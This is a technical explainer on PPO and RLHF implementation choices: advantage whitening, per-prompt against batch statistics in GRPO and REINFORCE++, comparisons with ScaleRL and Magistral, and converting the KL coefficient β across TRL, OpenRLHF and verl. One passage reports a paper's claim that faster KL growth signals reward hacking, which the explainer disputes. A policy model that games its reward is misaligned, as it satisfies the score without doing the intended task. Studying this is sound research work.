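| "Only until noon" | 0.67, −0.12, 0.90, 0.37 |
| A poor response | −0.9, −1.2, −0.6, −1.1 |
| A good response | 1.6, 2.0, 1.2, 1.8 |
| An average response | 0.1, −0.3, 0.2, 0.0 |

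The program splits the batch into two minibatches and reshuffles it for every pass. "Only until noon" might share a minibatch with the poor response in one pass and with the good response in the next:

| Token | Minibatch with the poor response | Minibatch with the good response | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only | 1.19 | −0.56 | 0.39 |
| until | 0.17 | −1.70 | −0.42 |
| noon | 1.49 | −0.22 | 0.63 |
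| (EOS) | 0.80 | −0.99 | 0.08 |

PPO makes all four tokens more probable in one pass and less probable in the other, although nothing about the response has changed.

Real minibatches are larger, and the effect shrinks accordingly. If all tokens in a response had the same advantage, all responses had the same length and the advantages were normally distributed, the typical errors would be:

| Responses that share statistics | Error in the mean, in standard deviations | Error in the standard deviation |
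|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 9% |
| 512 | 0.04 | 3% |

Advantages usually vary within a response, which makes the real errors somewhat smaller. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this noise is one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

The same problem arises when each GPU uses its own statistics. For example, splitting 512 responses across 64 GPUs leaves only 8 per GPU. Pooling the statistics, as OpenRLHF does, adds almost no overhead, because each GPU only has to share three numbers: the token count, the sum of the advantages and the sum of their squares. In verl, the function whitens all the responses it receives together, so the calling code determines which responses share statistics. If a trainer calls it once and splits the batch afterward, each response keeps the same advantages in every pass.

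Pooling the whitening statistics across GPUs matters most when responses aren't assigned to GPUs at random. A data loader that sorts responses by length to save padding might put the long ones on one GPU and the short ones on another. If long responses have lower advantages on average, whitening separately on each GPU would erase that difference, and the policy would not learn from it.

### When a batch has almost no spread

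Whitening stretches the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 whether or not they contain useful information. Suppose the value model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Early in training, real differences between tokens have a standard deviation of 1. Later, when most responses are about equally good, they have a standard deviation of only 0.1:

| | Real differences | Value model's errors |
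|---|---|---|
| Early, before whitening | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Early, after whitening | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Late, before whitening | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Late, after whitening | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Whitening gives the value model's errors twice as much weight in the late batch as in the early one, even though the value model is no worse in the late batch. These errors partly cancel when PPO averages over many tokens, but an almost uninformative batch still moves the policy about as far as an informative one.

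The code adds a constant of 10⁻⁸ to the variance, but this does little to limit how much whitening amplifies small differences between advantages. The constant only starts to matter when the standard deviation is near 0.0001. At a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening still multiplies every difference by 100.

This can happen when a policy has settled on nearly identical responses, when almost all answers are correct, or when tight clipping has given most responses the same reward. Logging $\sigma$ before whitening makes it visible. A program could also divide by the larger of $\sigma$ and a fixed minimum such as 0.1, though this minimum would be another constant in the units of the score.

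### Four choices of statistics

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) and *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk et al., 2020) studied implementation choices of this kind on control tasks. Later researchers did the same for language models, but mostly with methods that have no value model.

Such methods usually sample several responses to each prompt and compare each score with the average for that prompt. Take two prompts with four responses each. The scores are 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for prompt A, where the responses are almost equally good, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 for prompt B. The best and worst responses get these advantages:

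| Subtract | Divide by | A, best | A, worst | B, best | B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mean | nothing | 0.10 | −0.10 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| Prompt mean | prompt's standard deviation | 1.41 | −1.41 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| Prompt mean | batch's standard deviation | 0.06 | −0.06 | 1.90 | −1.90 |
| Batch mean | batch's standard deviation | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.07 | −2.14 |

GRPO divides by each prompt's own standard deviation, so a 0.1-point difference on a prompt whose scores vary little can count as much as a 3-point difference on one whose scores vary widely. Subtracting the batch mean can give even the worst response to a prompt a positive advantage if that prompt's scores are high.

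*GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for TRL's GRPO implementation, describes a `scale_rewards` setting that covers the three versions with a prompt mean and defaults to GRPO's own. The documentation warns that without any division, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw reward scale and the contents of the batch. OpenRLHF lets users choose among similar methods through a single option, but defaults to PPO with a value model.

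### Whole-batch against per-prompt statistics

In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for batch statistics. Their method drops the value model and whitens advantages over the whole batch. A variant that samples several responses per prompt first subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's responses.

Dividing an advantage by its own prompt's standard deviation gives a provably biased estimate, because each score also affects the number it is divided by. An exceptional response raises the standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage. Among $N$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$, however good the best response is. This limit is 1.73 for four responses and 2.65 for eight, but about 32 when the standard deviation is computed over a batch of 1,024.

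The same limit also contradicts their claim that advantages explode when all responses to a prompt score nearly the same. The numerator shrinks along with the denominator, so the advantages stay within the limit. But whitening gives trivial score differences more weight, as on prompt A.

One of their experiments used a learned reward model, trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts with four methods and tested it on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

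| Method | Responses per prompt | Benchmark score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ (batch statistics) | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO (prompt statistics) | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO (average of the prompt's other responses, no division) | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax (score of the most likely response, no division) | 2 | 45.1 | 805 |

REINFORCE++ and GRPO are tied. Hu and colleagues emphasize that GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. But the methods also differ in how many responses they sample per prompt and in where they apply the KL penalty. REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation and then adds the penalty to the loss. If scores for the same prompt had a standard deviation below 1 and both runs used the same β, GRPO's penalty was weaker relative to the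 reward, which alone could explain why its KL divergence rose faster.

Their other experiments used rewards for correct answers. The numbers are percentages except for the logic puzzles, where they are average scores:

| Training and test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, tested on the same problems | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Same training, tested on AIME 2025, one attempt | 0.0 | 2.5 |
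| Same training, tested on AIME 2025, 16 attempts | 0.4 | 40.0 |
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH problems, tested on AIME 2024 | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| MATH problems, tested on AMC 2023 | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH problems, tested on MATH-500 | 73.00 | 72.00 |

The largest gap comes from the least realistic setup, which had only 30 training problems. Even there, REINFORCE++ rarely solved a new problem. Its success rate with 16 attempts is exactly 16 times its rate with one, the highest ratio possible, so it must have solved hardly any problem more than once. After ordinary training on MATH, the differences are small and go in both directions. The lead on AIME 2024 is less than one problem out of 30.

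In a final comparison, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python tools. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 24.1% for REINFORCE++ with prompt means, 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO with a value model. About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from one benchmark, AIME 2025. The REINFORCE++ variant also used a different formula for the KL penalty, and the paper doesn't report the number of seeds for any of its results. PPO's lower accuracy is not evidence about whitening, because PPO wasn't also run with different statistics.

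### Prompt means with the batch's standard deviation

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the statistics more directly. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using PPO's clipped policy loss without a value model or KL penalty. Each batch had 128 prompts with 8 responses each. They sampled training sets of 5,000 problems at different levels of difficulty and tested on six mathematics benchmarks.

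With the prompt's mean reward subtracted, dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave clearly better accuracy than dividing by the prompt's, for both model sizes and on both easy and hard problems. In a separate test, removing the division from batch normalization helped on easy problems, where the model soon answered almost everything correctly and the standard deviation became very small, but made little difference on hard problems.

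Whitening magnifies small spreads in reward, such as those on easy data. If rewards are 0 or 1 and 99% of answers are correct, the batch's standard deviation is about 0.10. Each wrong answer then gets an advantage of about −10 and each correct one about 0.1, so a few mistakes have a large effect on the update.

Liu and colleagues credit dividing by the batch's standard deviation with keeping gradients smaller, but this depends on the data. Suppose the model solves 80% of the prompts every time and the other 20% half the time. The standard deviation is then 0.3 for the batch and 0.5 for each mixed prompt, so dividing by 0.3 gives the mixed prompts larger advantages than dividing by 0.5 would.

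They also report that batch normalization worked better with a larger reward scale, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. The formula subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so any change of scale cancels exactly. With no KL penalty and no value model, nothing else in the described method depends on that scale, so the difference must come from random variation between runs or from a step outside the formula. Their published configuration lists a single seed and they show the results only as curves, so random variation could also account for part of the other differences.

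Hugging Face cites this study when recommending the `"batch"` setting for GRPO, and Hu and colleagues list the study as third-party support for batch statistics. Jian Hu worked on both papers, so the support isn't fully independent.

### The comparison in ScaleRL

Khatri, Madaan et al. (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran longer experiments and found a much smaller effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt, a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, and no KL penalty. Every version subtracted the prompt's mean reward. One then divided by the prompt's standard deviation, another divided by the batch's, and a third did not divide.

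The three versions performed similarly after 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues chose the batch's standard deviation for their final recipe, ScaleRL, because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis. They later switched the finished recipe back to the prompt's standard deviation and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The run's accuracy limit, estimated from a fitted curve, stayed within their 0.02 error margin, which they had estimated from three runs of the same recipe. They conclude that normalization mainly affects how efficiently training uses compute, not how good the model can become.

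Hu and colleagues say this outcome shows that batch statistics were slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. The claim about final performance is too strong, since the difference is within the margin of error.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, reports results consistent with ScaleRL's. It compares minibatch statistics, prompt statistics and no normalization in GRPO, and finds no significant difference in accuracy or response length growth. The developers kept minibatch statistics because dividing by the prompt's standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

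In a separate Magistral experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, performance fell when the developers split a batch of 8,192 responses into more than two minibatches. The extra policy updates between rounds of sampling are a more plausible cause than noisy statistics, which are unlikely because even a quarter of the batch contains 2,048 responses.

ScaleRL found little difference between dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation and not dividing. This is unsurprising, because the division scales all advantages in a batch by the same factor, and Adam largely cancels a factor that changes slowly. Khatri and colleagues set Adam's ε to 10⁻¹⁵, which makes the cancellation almost complete. Only dividing by each prompt's standard deviation changes the relative weight of different prompts.

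### How far this carries over to PPO with learned scores

That choice has a limited effect when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. With 16 responses per prompt and rewards of 1 and −1, the standard deviation lies between 0.48 and 1, unless all the answers agree, in which case every advantage is zero. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most about 2. With 8 responses, the largest factor is 1.5.

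Learned scores have no such limits. In the example with prompts A and B, the factor is 32. Learned scores are also rarely exactly equal, so a prompt with equally good responses still produces nonzero advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores then scales the reward model's noise up to the size of an ordinary training signal. The risk that Hu and colleagues describe is therefore greater with a learned reward model than in most of the experiments, even though their own test with such a model ended in a tie.

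PPO users avoid much of this risk by default. A good value model predicts the typical score for each prompt, so subtracting its prediction has roughly the same effect as subtracting the prompt mean in the other methods. Whitening then divides by a standard deviation from the whole batch or minibatch. Ordinary PPO is thus closest to the version that Liu and colleagues preferred and that ScaleRL uses. The resemblance is weaker when the value model is poor, because differences between prompts then remain in the advantages, as they do when a batch mean is subtracted.

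These experiments are less useful for deciding whether PPO should whiten advantages at all. Liu and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues both trained without a KL penalty, so their results can't be used to tell how dividing the advantages changes their balance with a penalty in the loss. Neither group used a value model, whose errors whitening could magnify.

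## The same batch of scores in four implementations

Someone who copies a value of β from one PPO codebase into another also changes what it means, because the two normalize scores differently. These are the settings that apply when nobody changes them:

| Implementation | Zero point | Division by a deviation | Score clipping | Reward whitening | Advantage whitening | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
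| OpenAI's 2019 code | Pretrained model's responses average 0 | Yes, deviation of the same responses | Not stated | On, mean kept | On | 0.15 at first, then adaptive |
| InstructGPT recipe (March 2022) | Labelers' demonstrations average 0 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.02 |
| TRL 1.9.0 (July 2026) | Reward model's own | No setting | No setting | Off | Not stated | 0.05 |
| OpenRLHF 0.11.2 (October 2026), example command | Stored mean | Yes, stored deviation | −10 to 10 | Not stated | On | 0.01 |
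| verl 0.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On | Not stated |

The first row follows the guide by Huang and colleagues and gives the β for the 2019 story continuation tasks. The InstructGPT row comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and the TRL row from Hugging Face's documentation. The example command in OpenRLHF's package description turns on normalization and sets β. It doesn't set the clip range or advantage whitening, so those two cells show the defaults from OpenRLHF's guide to version 0.10.2.

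The verl row has many gaps because it covers only one source file. The functions in that file receive finished scores, subtract the KL penalty and compute advantages, so any earlier normalization would be elsewhere in the library. The file's advantage function whitens the advantages and originated in TRL's trainer, so TRL probably whitens them too, although this isn't in its documentation.

### One batch, step by step

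Suppose four responses to the same prompt have these raw scores, lengths and KL sums. The KL sum is the log-probability difference between the policy and the reference model, summed over all tokens.

| Response | Raw score | Tokens | KL sum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 30 | 6 |
| D | −2 | 30 | 3 |

For simplicity, the reward model's scores in this example have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 on every set of texts that an implementation uses for its statistics, whether pretrained samples, demonstrations or comparison data. In practice, the mean and standard deviation would differ somewhat between the three sets.

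The next table shows the terminal reward after each step, which is the score added at the last token, excluding that token's KL penalty. The number in parentheses is the terminal reward divided by the response's total KL penalty, which is β times its KL sum. In the 2019 code, for example, the gain and bias turn A's score into (10 − 2)/4 = 2. A's total KL penalty is 0.15 × 20 = 3, so the ratio is 0.67.

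| Implementation and step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 code: raw score | 10 (3.3) | 8 (10.7) | 4 (4.4) | −2 (−4.4) |
| 2019 code: gain and bias | 2 (0.67) | 1.5 (2.0) | 0.5 (0.56) | −1 (−2.2) |
| 2019 code: reward whitening | 8.09 (0.67) | 6.07 (2.0) | 2.02 (0.56) | −4.04 (−2.2) |
| InstructGPT: raw score | 10 (25) | 8 (80) | 4 (33) | −2 (−33) |
| InstructGPT: bias | 8 (20) | 6 (60) | 2 (17) | −4 (−67) |
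| TRL: raw score, no further step | 10 (10) | 8 (32) | 4 (13) | −2 (−13) |
| OpenRLHF: raw score | 10 (50) | 8 (160) | 4 (67) | −2 (−67) |
| OpenRLHF: stored mean and deviation | 2 (10) | 1.5 (30) | 0.5 (8.3) | −1 (−33) |
| OpenRLHF: clipping to ±10 | 2 (10) | 1.5 (30) | 0.5 (8.3) | −1 (−33) |

The reward whitening calculation also assumes that each response's KL sum is spread evenly over its tokens. The 120 per-token rewards then have a mean of −0.0175 and a standard deviation of 0.247. Dividing by 0.247 multiplies both scores and KL penalties by 4.04, so their ratios stay the same. By coincidence, this factor almost cancels the earlier division by 4.

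Whitening also adds a constant of 0.053 to every token, which the table leaves out. Over a whole response, this adds 2.13 points to A, which has 40 tokens, and 1.60 to C, which has 30. This length effect did not arise in the 2019 code, because its responses all had the same length.

Advantage whitening comes last and doesn't change the balance either.

The order of the four scores is the same in every row. The order of the total rewards, after subtracting the KL cost, is not:

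| Total reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 code, before whitening | −1.00 | 0.75 | −0.40 | −1.45 |
| 2019 code, after whitening | −1.91 | 4.10 | −0.02 | −4.27 |
| InstructGPT | 7.60 | 5.90 | 1.88 | −4.06 |
| TRL | 9.00 | 7.75 | 3.70 | −2.15 |
| OpenRLHF | 1.80 | 1.45 | 0.44 | −1.03 |

A gets the highest reward in three of the implementations. In the 2019 code it comes third, because the penalty for its 20 nats of drift is larger than what its high score adds.

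### The weight of the KL penalty

The ratios in parentheses are a poor way to compare implementations because they also depend on the zero point. A has a ratio of 10 in both TRL and OpenRLHF, but D has −13 in one and −33 in the other. Differences between responses don't depend on the zero point. A scores 2 raw points more than B, but its KL is 15 nats higher, so A gets the higher total only if the penalty per nat is less than 2/15 ≈ 0.133 raw points.

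This cost per nat is the effective β, which equals $\beta/g$ if an implementation multiplies scores by $g$ before subtracting the penalty:

| Implementation | β | $g$ | Effective β | Nats that one raw point pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 code | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| TRL | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| OpenRLHF | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 25 |

OpenRLHF has the smallest configured β, but with this reward model its penalty is twice as strong as InstructGPT's. The 2019 code's penalty is 30 times as strong as InstructGPT's. β also varies by task. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for summarizing Reddit posts, which would give an effective β of 0.12 here and put A narrowly ahead of B again.

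The comparison also depends on the reward model, because OpenRLHF's effective β is 0.01 times the stored standard deviation. It equals InstructGPT's when that deviation is 2 and TRL's when it is 5.

Leaving `--reward.normalize_enable` out of the OpenRLHF command would lower the effective β from 0.04 to 0.01.

### Converting β

If two implementations have the same effective β, their total rewards differ only by a constant offset and a common factor. Setting their values of $\beta/g$ equal gives the conversion:

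$$\beta_2 = \beta_1\,\frac{g_2}{g_1}.$$

To give OpenRLHF the same balance as TRL's default, β has to be 0.05 × 0.25/1 = 0.0125. On the example batch, this gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF's terminal reward | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| KL cost at β = 0.0125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.075 | 0.0375 |
| Total reward | 1.75 | 1.4375 | 0.425 | −1.0375 |
| Total reward × 4 + 2 | 9.00 | 7.75 | 3.70 | −2.15 |

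The last row is exactly TRL's total reward from the earlier table.

Two implementations that both standardize scores can still need different values of β, because they may compute $g$ from different texts. If the scores had a standard deviation of 3 on the pretrained model's responses, which the 2019 code uses, and 4 on the comparison data, which OpenRLHF uses, a β of 0.01 in OpenRLHF would correspond to 0.0133 in the 2019 code.

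An adaptive β can be converted only at the start of training, because the user sets only its starting value. The 2019 code would need to start with a β of 0.0125, a twelfth of its usual 0.15, to match TRL's initial balance between reward and KL penalty. Starting from 0.15, its controller would take at least 124,000 episodes to lower β that far, and it would stop at whatever β brought the KL divergence to the target of 6 nats.

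The formula also assumes a constant $g$ and little clipping, so with running statistics it holds for only one batch at a time.

### Other settings that need converting

Every other constant in score units has to change by the same factor as β. With $g$ going from 1 in TRL to 0.25 in OpenRLHF, the conversions are:

| Setting | In TRL | Equivalent in OpenRLHF | OpenRLHF's own default |
|---|---|---|---|
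| β | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |
| Value clip range | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Deduction for a missing EOS token | 1.0 in the examples | 0.25 | No such deduction |

The value clip range is the largest mismatch. OpenRLHF's range of 0.5 corresponds to 2 raw points, so converting only β would still let its value predictions move ten times as far per batch as TRL's before the clip took effect.

Converting a fixed score to a raw score requires the offset as well as the factor. The 2019 code gives invalid responses a score of −1, which corresponds to a raw score of −2 here, the same as D's. OpenRLHF's example gives responses that hit the length limit a score of −0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.

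Converting these constants doesn't remove every difference. TRL's default λ is 0.95, while OpenRLHF's is 1. OpenRLHF also gives the policy and the value model separate optimizers and gradient-norm limits, so large value gradients can't shrink the policy's update through a shared limit.

The KL penalty also depends on response length, because it is summed over tokens. TRL's default response length is 53 tokens, while OpenRLHF's example command allows 1,024. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, the KL sum is 2.65 nats for 53 tokens and 51 nats for 1,024. At an effective β of 0.05, the penalty rises from 0.13 to 2.6 raw points. A β tuned on short summaries can therefore be far too large for long answers scored by the same reward model.

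### When implementations measure KL differently

The conversion also assumes that both implementations compute the same KL sum for the same response, which they may not.

One reason is the sampling temperature. A program applies it by dividing the logits by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. The 2019 code uses the same divided logits to compute the log probabilities in the KL penalty. When Huang and colleagues left out this step in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

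InstructGPT sampled at a temperature of 1, while TRL's default is 0.7. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal logits and the policy's logits differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the policy samples the first token 73% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.11 nats. At 0.7, these rise to 81% and 0.20 nats. With the same networks and the same β, the KL penalty is 1.8 times as large at 0.7.

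The estimator can differ too. TRL's `kl_estimator` setting accepts `k1`, the default, and `k3`. For a token whose log probability is higher by $d$ under the policy than under the reference model, they are

$$k_1 = d, \qquad k_3 = e^{-d} - 1 + d.$$

`k1` and `k3` both equal the KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, but they can differ widely for a single response. In the opening-hours example, the four differences of 0.2, −0.4, 1.0 and 0.6 give a total of 1.4 under `k1` and 0.63 under `k3`. At a β of 0.05, the penalty would be 0.07 with `k1` and 0.03 with `k3`.

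Hugging Face's documentation describes `k3` as unbiased, with lower variance, and adds that it "appears to be a strictly better estimator". But OpenRLHF's guide calls `k1` the only sensible choice when the penalty is part of the reward. A small calculation supports OpenRLHF's advice. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives the first one 0.6. A penalty should push that probability back down.

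PPO treats the penalty as a fixed reward for the sampled token. The push on the first token's logit is therefore the average, over both tokens, of the penalty times the gradient of the sampled token's log probability:

| Estimator | Value at the first token | Value at the second token | Resulting push on the first token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `k1` | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.097β downward |
| `k3` | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.003β upward |

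With `k3` in the reward, the penalty's gradient points slightly in the wrong direction. `k3` estimates the divergence correctly on average, but the gradient depends on how the penalty's values differ between tokens, so a correct average doesn't make it a correct reward. No choice of β makes a run with `k3` in the reward equivalent to one with `k1`. This calculation doesn't apply when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because the gradient then passes through the estimator.

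### What a paper has to report

The InstructGPT paper describes its PPO setup in unusual detail. Its appendix specifies a β of 0.02, batches of 512 responses split into 8 minibatches, a single pass over each batch, a policy clip range of 0.2 and no discounting. OpenAI also used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy size, so this β meant the same penalty for all of them. But the appendix doesn't give the standard deviation of that reward model's scores, so readers can't tell how strong the penalty was relative to typical score differences. It also omits λ and any value clip range.

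The InstructGPT paper doesn't specify whether advantages were whitened, which also affects how to reuse its pretraining coefficient. OpenAI added gradients from ordinary language modeling on pretraining text to the PPO gradients, with a coefficient of 27.8. If the PPO code whitened its advantages, someone whose reward model gives scores on a different scale could keep this coefficient. If it didn't, scores and value predictions four times as large would produce PPO gradients four times as large, and the coefficient would have to rise to about 111 to preserve the balance.

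To make a run repeatable, a paper needs to give:

- the reward model's weights, or at least the mean and standard deviation of its raw scores on a named set of texts
- every shift, division and clip applied to the scores, in order, with the numbers used and whether they changed during training
- β and, if it was adaptive, its starting value, target, horizon and final value
- the KL estimator, the sampling temperature, and whether the penalty was in the reward or the loss
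- which tokens shared statistics for reward or advantage whitening, and whether the whitening kept the mean
- the score or deduction for unfinished responses, and whether the code applied it before or after normalization
- how the value model was initialized, with γ, λ, the value clip range and the value-loss coefficient
- the length limit, the batch and minibatch sizes and the number of passes over each batch.

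The exact library version belongs on the list too. TRL's default β was adaptive and started at 0.2 in the former trainer, but it is fixed at 0.05 in version 1.9.0. A changed default like this produces no error message, whereas OpenRLHF's renamed options make old commands fail, so the user notices. The safest solution is to publish the complete configuration, including settings the researchers left at their defaults.

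### What to log

Two batches are enough to measure the effective β without reading the code. The first is taken before any update, when the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-probability difference should be zero. If any isn't, active dropout or mishandled padding is a likely cause. The 2019 code turned dropout off and adjusted the position numbers for padding to avoid such differences.

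The user can then calculate $g$ by dividing the difference between two responses' processed scores by the difference between their raw scores. In OpenRLHF, A and B have raw scores of 10 and 8 and processed scores of 2 and 1.5, so $g$ is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Once the policy has moved, dividing a response's KL penalty by its KL sum gives β. For A, β is 0.20/20 = 0.01, and the effective β is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. In TRL, dividing the logged metric `objective/non_score_reward` by `objective/kl` gives β, apart from a possible minus sign.

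During training, the raw score and the KL divergence are most useful together. Suppose two supposedly identical runs have trained for the same number of episodes. If one has both a higher raw score and a higher KL divergence, its penalty is probably weaker. If their KL divergences match but one has a lower raw score, the cause is more likely the value model, the optimizer or clipping. TRL's `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score minus the penalty, is less suited to comparing libraries because its units change with the normalization.

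An average KL divergence that stays below zero under `k1` also indicates a bug. The log probabilities must come from a different distribution than the one that produced the samples, for example because the temperatures differ.

TRL logs the fraction of clipped value predictions as `val/clipfrac_avg`. If it stays high long after the start of training, the clip range is probably too narrow for the scale of the scores. The variance of the value targets reflects that scale more directly, since multiplying all rewards by 4 multiplies the variance by 16. *Regression Report*, a page of training curves that compares OpenAI's 2019 code with its reproduction, includes both quantities and the KL coefficient among 17 metrics from the original code.

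Response length needs its own plot. OpenRLHF logs it, but TRL's documented metrics include the number of EOS tokens and not the length. Length also helps interpret the KL curve. A has 20 nats over 40 tokens, or 0.5 nats per token, and B has 5 nats over 20 tokens, or 0.25 per token. If the KL sum rises while the KL per token stays flat, responses are getting longer but the policy isn't drifting further at each token.
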